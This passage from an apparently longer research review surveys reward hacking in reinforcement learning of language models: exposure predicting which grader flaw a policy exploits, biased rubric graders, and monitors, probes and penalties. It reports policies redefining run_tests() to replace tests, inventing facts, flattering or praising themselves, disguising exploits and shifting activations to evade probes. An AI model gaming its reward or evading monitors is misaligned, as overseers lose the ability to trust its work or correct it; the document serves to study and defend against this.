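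Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. They take the responses that contain the trigger, compute the advantage each would get from a correct grader, and average the results. A positive figure means that responses with the trigger are usually better than the others in their group. They then trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern:

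| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that accompany correct work spread as the policy learns the task, even if they start out rare, and learning then stalls. A common phrase that accompanies bad work makes the policy collapse, as in the "reason step by" run, where it ended up repeating the prompt over and over. A rarer phrase that accompanies bad work tends to disappear, because the policy earns more reward by solving the sums.

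The grader's initial error rate doesn't predict these outcomes. In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one. In another, it accepted near misses in only one direction, either too high or too low. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but trained worse models, apparently because it pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

In these experiments, a model learned to exploit the flaw only if it triggered the flaw during training and was rewarded for it consistently enough. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word "python", so it trained as if the flaw did not exist. When the grader rewarded "python" only half the time, the base models did not learn to exploit it, so an inconsistent flaw can be safer than a consistent one. The main results held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model.

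Policies also learn to avoid false rejections, which usually does less damage. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and went on to learn arithmetic.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

Egashira and colleagues chose the flaws themselves. A developer who uses a real model grader has to deal with many flaws at once, and would like to know before training which of them the policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this with a quantity they call exposure:

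E = N × f × a

Here N is the number of responses in one training step, f is the share of the policy's responses that show a given pattern, and a is the share of problems on which the grader accepts that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded responses with that pattern per step at the start of training.

In one of their runs, each step had 256 responses. The policy sometimes wrote "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." This boast made up 2.13% of its responses, and the grader accepted it on 61% of problems:

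256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33

The policy also sometimes wrote that its answer was correct and that certain theorems could prove it, without giving any. The grader accepted this empty explanation on 90% of problems, but it made up only 0.59% of responses:

256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.36

A developer who tested only the grader would worry more about the empty explanation. The policy exploited the boast, starting at step 60.

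To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues used 14 such patterns, ranging from a lone "{" to fake system notices. They took 13 from Huang and colleagues' tests of graders and the other, "Thought process:", from Zhao and colleagues. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which by itself produced one of the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses.

The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 examples of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy and rotated these shares, so a pattern that was rare in one version was common in another. They then sampled 4,000 responses from each version on each set of problems to measure how often each pattern appeared.

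The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps with seven graders. Four graders scored answers to either hard or easy problems in 24 runs, three others scored answers to hard problems in nine runs, and the last three runs used a policy without planted patterns. The model grader's verdict was the only reward, while a program that the policy could not influence checked whether the answers were correct. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once wrong responses that used it and that the grader accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

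Policies exploited the grader in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern they exploited had the highest exposure, which is a pattern's frequency multiplied by its acceptance rate. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the starting step t roughly followed

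ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln E

so doubling the exposure about halves the time. For the boast, the formula gives step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. Thirteen of the runs on hard problems had a planted pattern above that level, and 12 of them ended in exploitation.

Planting 14 patterns in a quarter of the examples is a heavy intervention, so Lyu and colleagues added six runs with only two patterns each, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The run with the boast was one of these. They chose pairs for which exposure predicted a different pattern from either frequency alone or acceptance alone, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six runs, and exploitation always began within the predicted range, though earlier than the formula's central estimate.

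### Why exploitation came only on hard problems

All 12 cases of exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The first 24 runs form 12 pairs that differ only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the grader on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

The likely explanation is that GRPO gives rare successes larger advantages. Early in training, the graders that proved vulnerable accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore gets an advantage about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one.

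Training also reinforces a pattern on average only if the grader accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. Where the grader accepts 65% of all responses, a boast that it accepts 61% of the time is slightly less likely to earn reward than an honest attempt. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which may explain part of the gap. The result fits Wu and Tang's finding that models went back to rewriting their tests when they rarely earned reward by solving problems.

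The shop might therefore train its agent on simple refunds first, so that honest work earns reward early. Lyu and colleagues kept the difficulty fixed within each run, so their results don't show whether the protection would last once the shop introduced harder complaints.

### What happens after a developer fixes one flaw

Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, the kind of fix a developer might make after discovering a flaw. The policy exploited the grader in all four repeats.

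In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the grader accepted most often. This didn't change the outcome, because the policy exploited a different pattern, as it had before. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited before, but the policy switched to another one, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in three of the four runs, but it didn't correctly predict the acceptance rate in any of them. In the fourth run, the wrong prediction involved a fake system notice, which the grader accepted on 30% of problems. The notice offered almost no benefit, because the grader accepted 26% of all the policy's responses.

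A second pattern can take over even if nobody blocks the first. This happened in six runs, and each time the grader accepted the second pattern more often than the first. In two of the two-pattern runs, both with Qwen2.5-7B as the grader, the policy began exploiting "{" at step 40, then "Thought process:" at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other. The grader accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%, so "Thought process:" still had an advantage once most responses were a lone bracket.

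A developer who fixes one flaw in the grader therefore needs to measure the remaining flaws again, using the current policy. The policy has changed since the original measurements, and a pattern that was too rare to matter then may now be common.

### How far the planted patterns reach

In the three runs without planted patterns, the policy did not exploit the grader. Even if a grader had accepted all 14 patterns, the policy's natural exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern exploited first. The evidence also comes from a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy working on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

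Planting isn't always necessary, though. Nobody planted "Thought process:" in Zhao and colleagues' policy. A run of 300 steps also leaves little time for rare behaviour to be rewarded. At 19 in 174,760, a run with as many rollouts as DeepSeek's R1-Zero would contain about 580 of these responses. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, the first pattern to take hold had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before exploitation began. The comparison is rough, because the 580 would include all 14 patterns and be spread over 10,400 steps. But it gives a reason to doubt that a flaw is harmless just because the policy didn't exploit it in a short run.

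### Biases in a rubric grader

A grader of open-ended work can have subtle biases, such as one that may lead it to favour replies that flatter the reader or contain self-praise. These biases are hard to study because nobody knows a reply's true quality and several biases may affect its score at once.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added biases of their own to the reward. In their training environment, CHERRL, a language model first scores a reply against a rubric. A second grader then adds 0.5 to the score if it finds one particular feature in the reply. Because the two scores are separate, the researchers can see when the policy starts to earn the bonus at the expense of the rubric score.

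Wang and colleagues tested biases toward four features: certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed three-part format. The policy was Qwen3-4B, both graders were Qwen3.5-27B, and the tasks came from HealthBench and from VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations of bias and task set. It did not learn to use blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench, which Wang and colleagues attribute to these features being rare in replies to those tasks.

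| Tasks | Bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |

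The first three rows show scores on HealthBench, and the others show scores on IFBench, a test of instruction following. Without an added bias, training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3.

The odds ratio explains much of the difference in timing. It is the odds of finding the feature in a successful reply divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, measured over the first 60 steps of training. If 10% of successful replies and 17% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.10 / 0.90) / (0.17 / 0.83), or 0.54. A ratio near 1 means the feature is about equally common in both.

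When a feature appears in good replies, the rubric rewards it too, so the policy produces it more often and has more chances to collect the bonus. When it appears mostly in bad replies, as self-praise did, lower rubric scores delay its spread. Within each set of tasks, the policy began exploiting the biases in order of their odds ratios, highest first, though with only three biases per set, that could partly be chance. The pattern is also imperfect between sets, since the policy exploited blessing phrases on HealthBench earlier than certain words on VerInstruct, even though the blessing phrases had a lower ratio.

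Once exploitation starts, it seems to grow faster when the policy can produce the feature more easily. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the words every time, self-praise 95% of the time and the format only 66% of the time. In training, the format also spread much more slowly than the other features. Its share among high-scoring replies took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and the size of the bonus hardly affected this.

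Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage, leaving the model worse at both kinds of task than it was before training. This fits the results with trigger words, where a trigger that accompanied bad work caused more harm than one that accompanied good work. A training run that shows no problems in the first few hundred steps could therefore still end in one of the worse outcomes.

General tests may not reveal the damage either. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the VerInstruct policy that learned to praise itself scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect the evaluator shares some of the preferences the policies learned to satisfy.

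The experiment used only one small policy, and its bonus of 0.5 for a single feature is probably a stronger and clearer signal than most natural biases give. The rubric score used as the standard also comes from a language model.

### Whether a better grader is the cure

The obvious remedy is a grader without these flaws, and some graders come close. One is xVerify-0.5B-I, a small model trained specifically to compare an answer with a reference and reply "Correct" or "Incorrect". In tests by Lyu and colleagues, it accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it in six runs. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with a larger xVerify model as the grader, and the policy's reward stayed within 0.004 of the true score at every point they reported.

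General-purpose graders may also be improving. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B, released later that year, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other patterns. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a policy against the newer model because they calculated that even the pattern it accepted most often would earn less than 0.17 rewards per step.

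Gupta and Joshi report that in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments, the share of newly credited rubric criteria that the policy had not really met grew from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader. There was no such trend with a strong grader.

A more accurate grader can still be easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for grading to produce R1-Distill-Verifier. Lyu and colleagues measured the accuracy of both models on 1,000 ordinary answers, half of them correct, and used each as the grader to train the same three starting policies on hard problems.

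| Grader | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 98.5% | At most 0.4% | At most 0.4% | 0 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier | 97.9% | 63% | 61% | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3% | 13% | 37% | 1 of 3 |

Fine-tuning made the grader better at judging real attempts and much worse at rejecting empty ones. The accuracy test could not show this, because a policy that has not yet learned to cheat almost never writes a lone bracket. Qwen2.5-7B scored 98.7% on the same test, slightly higher than xVerify, but policies exploited it in both two-pattern runs that used it.

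Size isn't a reliable guide either, as Zhao and colleagues found. Their accuracy figures come from VerifyBench, a benchmark that people labelled.

| Grader | Accuracy | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one answer and dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
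| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger Qwen model solves the question, compares the reference with its own solution and then accepts whatever the policy wrote. When they removed the question from the prompt, its average acceptance of near-empty answers fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions. Asking the grader to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts had no consistent effect, reducing false acceptances from 51.4% to 5.3% on one general set of questions but raising them from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K.

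A grader's results can also change with the prompt and the problems. Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 24% of the MATH problems in Zhao and colleagues' test. Lyu and colleagues measured 86% with different instructions and mathematics problems. A developer should therefore test the grader with the exact prompt and settings that the training run will use.

The last row of the table shows the effect of targeted training on a grader, Master-RM-7B. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these as wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. None of the ten near-empty answers was in the training data, so the grader had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. It also agreed with human verdicts as often as GPT-4o did. But they tested it only on fixed answers and did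 not train a policy against it.

Gupta and Joshi describe another study that did include training, in which five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed against the original grader, mostly into empty responses. After the researchers fine-tuned the grader on phrases that had fooled it, none of the eight collapses seen across two datasets happened again. A new search still found phrases that fooled the improved graders 8.75% to 31% of the time.

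A stronger grader can also change what the policy learns to exploit and make the exploitation harder to see. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which policies exploited graders that gave verdicts without reasoning, regardless of the graders' size. Policies trained with reasoning graders scored well even with the separate, stronger grader that the researchers used as the standard, because they had learned to write answers that exploited that grader too. One of these policies won 89.6% of its comparisons in a creative-writing benchmark.

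A developer who can run a reliable check only occasionally may still benefit from it. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the flawed checker and the correct one. Using the correct checker every tenth step was enough to prevent most of the loss from milder flaws, but the "python" flaw required it every second step. In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to give the right answer too.

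The evidence therefore supports choosing the grader that least often accepts the bad responses a particular policy can produce. A grader's general accuracy and model size are poor substitutes for measuring this. For the refund agent, the shop could sample a few thousand rollouts from the untrained agent, have people find the bad ones that the grader accepted, group them by what they have in common, and fix the most frequent kind first.

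### Stronger policies and longer tasks

That procedure becomes less reliable as policies improve. A sample of 4,000 rollouts will usually miss a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000, and a large training run may contain millions of rollouts. Lyu and colleagues also knew which 14 patterns to look for, whereas a frontier model could fool the grader in a way that nobody knows to look for.

A stronger model's mistakes may be more convincing. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a grader that had no reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. The test involved no training, but it suggests that a grader's acceptance rate can rise simply because the policy gets better at writing plausible answers.

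Long tasks could make an agent more or less likely to learn an exploit. An exploit that needs several unusual steps in a row is rare at first. If a refund agent has to take three such steps, each with an independent 5% chance, only about one rollout in 8,000 will contain all three. However, some of the steps may also be useful for legitimate work, and training would then make them more common, as it did with the biases that appeared in good replies. Legitimate success is also rare on long tasks, so an exploit that succeeds gets a large advantage.

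A convincing experiment with agents would start from a frontier model without planted patterns and train it separately with graders of different strengths, including some weaker than the model. It would also need a standard that the model can't fool, such as the payment ledger combined with human review of the rollouts, because a second language model might share the grader's flaws.

If a better grader prevents exploitation, true success should keep rising with the reward, even on the hardest tasks and well beyond the usual number of steps. A new search for flaws, using rollouts from the trained agent, should also find none that the agent exploits often enough to matter. If exploitation only starts later, or shifts to behaviour that only human readers notice, the better grader has not prevented it. The result should also hold when the policy becomes more capable than the grader, since developers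 who train frontier models may have no stronger model to use.

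## Whether exploitation can be caught during training

A developer without a flawless grader may still be able to stop exploitation once it begins. Supporters of model graders argue that people can watch a training run, notice when the policy starts to exploit the grader, correct the grading prompt and resume from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). OpenPipe did something similar after the reward for its headline-writing model suddenly jumped. This approach depends on people noticing the exploit in time and continuing to watch after the repair, because a policy can soon switch to another exploit, as two of the policies trained by Lyu and colleagues did.

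### Reward curves as warning signs

Microsoft's platform plots average reward on both the training tasks and a separate set of validation tasks. Microsoft tells customers that if the two curves diverge significantly, the model might be reward hacking and the grader needs more work.

A gap between the curves shows that the policy has learned something that works only on the training tasks, such as memorised answers. A grader flaw that affects every task doesn't create a gap, because the same grader scores both sets of tasks. Suppose the shop's grader adds 0.2 to any reply containing "your refund is on its way". As the policy learns to write the phrase everywhere, both curves rise together, just as they would if its replies were improving.

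Mahmoud and colleagues scored answers to held-out questions with the training grader and with their panel of three stronger models. In all four main runs, the training grader's score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint. With the weak grader, the panel's score peaked around the middle of training, so a developer who kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward would have kept a policy that the panel scored lower than an earlier one. By step 450, the medical policy had lost a quarter of its gains on HealthBench.

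Scoring the same rollouts with a different grader is more informative. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the rubric criteria that the training grader had newly credited and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. Some disagreement is normal, so the warning sign is a rise in this share. With the weak grader, it rose from 63% to 75% on science questions, similar to the rise on medical questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects.

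The panel needs three calls to frontier models for every criterion, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper signal. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how probable the same policy finds those answers without the rubric:

Δ = average of (ℓ without rubric − ℓ with rubric)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. Δ is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. Within each run, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. But the panel graded with the same rubrics, so neither signal can reveal what a rubric leaves out.

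OpenAI recommends comparing the model grader's scores with those of human experts, because a policy that exploits the grader will get high scores from the grader and low scores from the experts. But experts can read only a small sample of rollouts. If 5% of rollouts contain an exploit, experts would have to read 59 chosen at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit, and 299 if 1% do.

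The experts also have to recognise the exploit. For CHERRL, the environment with deliberately biased graders, five of the paper's authors labelled 120 responses without seeing the training step or reward. Any two of them agreed 85% of the time on average, but they had a definition of the feature to look for, which a developer would not have.

### An agent that reads the training log

A language model can read many more rollouts than a person can. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches a training log for the step at which exploitation began, so that the developer knows which checkpoints are still safe to use. The agent sees each rollout's step, prompt, response, rubric and score, but not the bias that the researchers added. It compares early and late responses, guesses which feature the policy might be exploiting, and runs Python code to count how often that feature appears at different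 steps. It then searches more closely around the step where the feature starts to spread.

The table compares the agent's estimates with those of a simpler monitor, a language model that examined samples from 16 steps, one step at a time.

| Tasks and bias | Exploitation began | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | Step 68 | 75 | Missed |
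| HealthBench, certain words | Step 91 | 86 | Missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | Step 460 | 454 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, certain words | Step 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | Step 301 | 383 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | Step 478 | 482 | 332 |

The detection agent's estimate of when exploitation began was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the three-part format. That feature spread so gradually that its start ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on which of the researchers' thresholds was used. General coding agents also found exploitation in all six runs, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. The simple monitor missed exploitation in half of the runs, and showing it the rewards didn't help. A feature such as a friendly closing phrase looks harmless in a single response and becomes suspicious only when it spreads. The detection agent cost about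 five cents per run.

These results do not show how soon the agent would raise an alarm during training, because it had the complete log, including late steps where the exploit was common. All six runs contained exploitation, so they also cannot be used to measure a false-alarm rate. The agent can also misidentify the cause of an exploit even when it closely estimates when the exploit began. With a different underlying model, it placed the start of self-praise on HealthBench only one step early but blamed a formatting template, so a developer who acted on that report would have fixed the wrong flaw.

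### Penalties and filters based on a monitor

A monitor can also act during training without waiting for a person. It checks every rollout for signs of exploitation, and the training code either subtracts a penalty from the reward or drops the rollout. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested both methods on Qwen3-4B, usually with ten runs per setting. They used three environments:

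- In coding, the prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will check the solution. The policy can define its own function with that name and so replace the tests.
- In medical chat, the patient suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. The policy gets half the normal reward for agreeing with a wrong one.
- In biography writing, the number of facts counts twice as much as their accuracy, so the policy invents facts.

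One type of monitor was a probe, a small network that reads the policy's internal activations. The other was a judge, Qwen3 235B, which had a general description of reward hacking but no description of the loophole. Wong and colleagues measured how often each flagged exploits and other responses:

| Environment | Monitor | Exploits flagged | Other responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Probe | 51% | 9.6% |
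| Coding | Probe, more sensitive | 88% | 39.7% |
| Coding | Judge | 67% | 3.5% |
| Medical chat | Probe | 18% | 10.4% |
| Medical chat | Probe, more sensitive | 75% | 48.1% |
| Medical chat | Judge | 14% | 3.2% |
| Biography | Probe | 62% | 27.1% |
| Biography | Probe, more sensitive | 68% | 32.2% |
| Biography | Judge | 29% | 25.4% |

When exploitation is rare, most of the responses a judge flags are honest, even if its false-alarm rate is low. If 1% of coding responses are exploits, the judge flags about five honest responses for every exploit.

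In the coding environment, Wong and colleagues subtracted a penalty as large as the reward for a correct program whenever the monitor flagged a response. Most runs still ended in exploitation. Policies trained with the judge solved 12.7% of the test problems, barely more than the untrained model. They had learned to make exploits look legitimate. With the judge, 29% of exploits had an explanation after the code and 21% printed labelled test cases, compared with 5% for each without a monitor.

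A simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, with random errors, did at least as well as the real monitors. An exploit earned 3.5 points and lost 3 when flagged, so it averaged 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt earned 0.5 for code that ran and 3 more if it was correct. With a 35% success rate and a 10% chance of a false alarm, it averaged 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. By the same arithmetic, honest attempts earn more than exploits on average once the policy solves more than 20% of the problems. With a real monitor, the policy can raise the average reward from exploits by learning which ones the monitor misses.

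A judge's accuracy before training was again a poor predictor of how well policies trained with it would perform. GLM 5.1 was slightly less accurate than Qwen3 235B on the researchers' test, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems.

Larger penalties suppressed exploitation better but also increased the reward the policy could gain by evading the monitor. With the largest penalty, scaled to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless responses that the probe didn't flag, including one that only printed "Hello, world!"

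Dropping flagged rollouts avoids some of this pressure, and it stopped policies from changing their activations to escape the probe. But it doesn't penalise the exploit, and even with perfect labels, four of ten runs ended in exploitation. The labels covered only responses that replaced the tests without solving the problem. Responses that replaced the tests and solved the problem still earned full reward, so the policy learned to replace the tests.

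Wong and colleagues then combined more sensitive monitors, easier problems, stronger judges and, for probes, dropping instead of penalties. In medical chat, this cut exploitation by more than 22 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. The biography results were less clear-cut:

| Biography policy | Detail | Accuracy of facts | Writing quality |
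|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Trained without a monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Simple judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge stopped the exploitation, but the policy's accuracy rose only about a third as much as it did without the loophole. So a monitor can stop exploitation without restoring everything the policy would otherwise have learned. A developer who relied on the overall score would have wrongly preferred the policy that invented facts, which scored 1.46, to the one trained with the improved judge, which scored only 1.25.

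### When the monitor becomes another grader

Once a monitor affects the reward, the policy is trained to maximise

r − λm

where r is the original reward, m is the monitor's score and λ is the weight of the penalty. The policy can increase this by giving up the exploit or by finding a version of it that the monitor misses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, applies this objection to any measure that serves as a penalty or decides when training stops. It cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

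One of Wong and colleagues' runs supports the objection even though the policy never exploited its grader. They made the probe so sensitive that it flagged about 60% of responses at first, all of them false alarms. The policy's activations gradually changed until the probe flagged almost nothing, while the responses looked normal throughout. The probe's detection rate on a fixed set of known exploits fell from 89% to 48%, which would have left the developer with a much weaker monitor.

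Evasion can also carry over to monitors that played no part in training. In three runs where the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34% on the same responses. A second language model held back for checking is therefore not fully independent of the first.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports a better outcome. Adjusting the reward with either of two monitors, one of them a linear probe, kept exploitation low in all three runs, while direct penalties were less reliable. After 720 steps, both monitors still flagged nearly all of 278 known exploits, with few false alarms. The test used the same responses before and after training, so the result suggests that these monitors did not suffer the loss of sensitivity that Wong and colleagues saw. The test does not measure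 whether the monitors would recognise a new exploit.

Training against a monitor doesn't always ruin it, but developers can't yet tell in advance when it will. Using the monitor only to alert a person should put much less optimization pressure on it. In one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs, a penalty could affect 102,400 responses, whereas a developer responding to alarms might make only a few decisions.

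### Limits that don't depend on detection

Some methods make exploitation less likely without identifying it. The most common is the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues found no better than stopping training early. A small change in behaviour can raise the reward a lot while adding little to the penalty. Suppose a policy opens 5% of its replies with an apology and learns to open all of them that way, with no other change. The KL divergence is then ln(1 / 0.05), or about 3. At the weight of 0.001 that Wong and colleagues used, the penalty is at most 0.003, compared with a reward of 3 for a correct program. All their unmonitored runs on hard problems ended in exploitation despite this penalty.

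Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward. A few extra brackets can turn a rejected answer into an accepted one, for example, while a good answer should stay good after small changes. They therefore maximise

J − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected reward, ‖∇J‖ is the size of its gradient (how steeply the reward changes with the policy's weights) and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the reward. Approximating the penalty takes a second gradient calculation at slightly shifted weights. In one set-up, that raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is minor next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

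The method was tested on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 policies. The model grader was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the policies' true accuracy.

| Grader | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
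| Model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, policies learned to exploit the model grader with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Both penalties prevented that collapse, and gradient regularisation worked better. Still, the larger policy did better when graded by rules without a penalty than when graded by the model with gradient regularisation. The figures for the larger policy appear to come from single runs.

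The KL penalty works better if the developer periodically resets its reference point to the current policy. On a summarisation task, this beat the standard penalty for three of the four models that Ackermann and colleagues tested.

In the runs without a penalty, the gradient grew as exploitation began, so its size could be a warning sign that takes little compute to track. Ackermann and colleagues caution that some exploits might lie in flat regions, for example if the grader accepts many variations of the same trick. Gradient regularisation could then encourage the exploit, and the size of the gradient would not reveal it. They did not see this in their experiments.

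Exploitation is also less common on easier problems. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in exploitation on the easy problems, compared with all of them on the hard ones. Doubling the length of the easy runs made almost no difference, so the easier problems did not merely delay exploitation. The order of the problems can also affect when exploitation takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) use a few small training runs to build a simulator that predicts when this will happen under other training plans. They used it to find orderings of the same tasks that allowed 96.6% more training before exploitation. They prefer prediction to intervening during training because intervention encourages models to hide what they do. However, SimHack predicts only exploitation that someone can already detect.

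### Changing the grader as the policy changes

A policy has less time to learn to exploit a flaw if the grader keeps changing. Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe a software library that picks the grading prompt at random for each call. This could help if the prompts have different flaws, since Egashira and colleagues' base models did not learn to exploit a flaw that earned reward only half the time. But a flaw in the grader model itself would affect every prompt. It would be safer to choose one prompt for each group, so that differences in strictness between prompts cancel out.

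The same library can cap the grader's score at 0.2 when an answer shares no words with the documents the agent retrieved. A persuasive but made-up answer then earns little, but the policy can avoid the cap by copying a phrase from a document. Lyngkhoi and colleagues' main result is a rise from 60% to 69% on questions about contracts, measured before and after training, so it doesn't show whether either defence works.

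With rubrics, the developer can vary which criteria count. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves some criteria out of the score, which limits how much any single one can influence training. Other methods add criteria during training. According to *CARE* (2026), one method finds new criteria by comparing the current policy's responses with those of a reference policy, and another compares all the responses to the same prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a research agent, DR Tulu, whose training adds rules against exploits as they appear. Someone or something has to notice an exploit before such a rule can be added. Each change to the criteria also makes new rewards hard to compare with old ones, so the developer needs to rescore a fixed set of responses.

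Repairing the rubric in advance avoids that problem. *RubricArmor* has one language model write bad answers that score well and another revise the rubric to reject them. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 settings. A language model also checks which of the high-scoring answers are actually bad, so its mistakes can end up in the rubric.

### An order of checks for the refund agent

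Before training, the shop should choose a check that will never supply the reward, such as the payment ledger and staff who read the replies. A second language model is a weaker choice because evasion learned against one model can also work on another. The shop can attack its own rubric as RubricArmor does, measure which exploits the untrained agent already produces, and begin training on complaints the agent can often resolve. It should also save examples of known exploits to test any monitor later.

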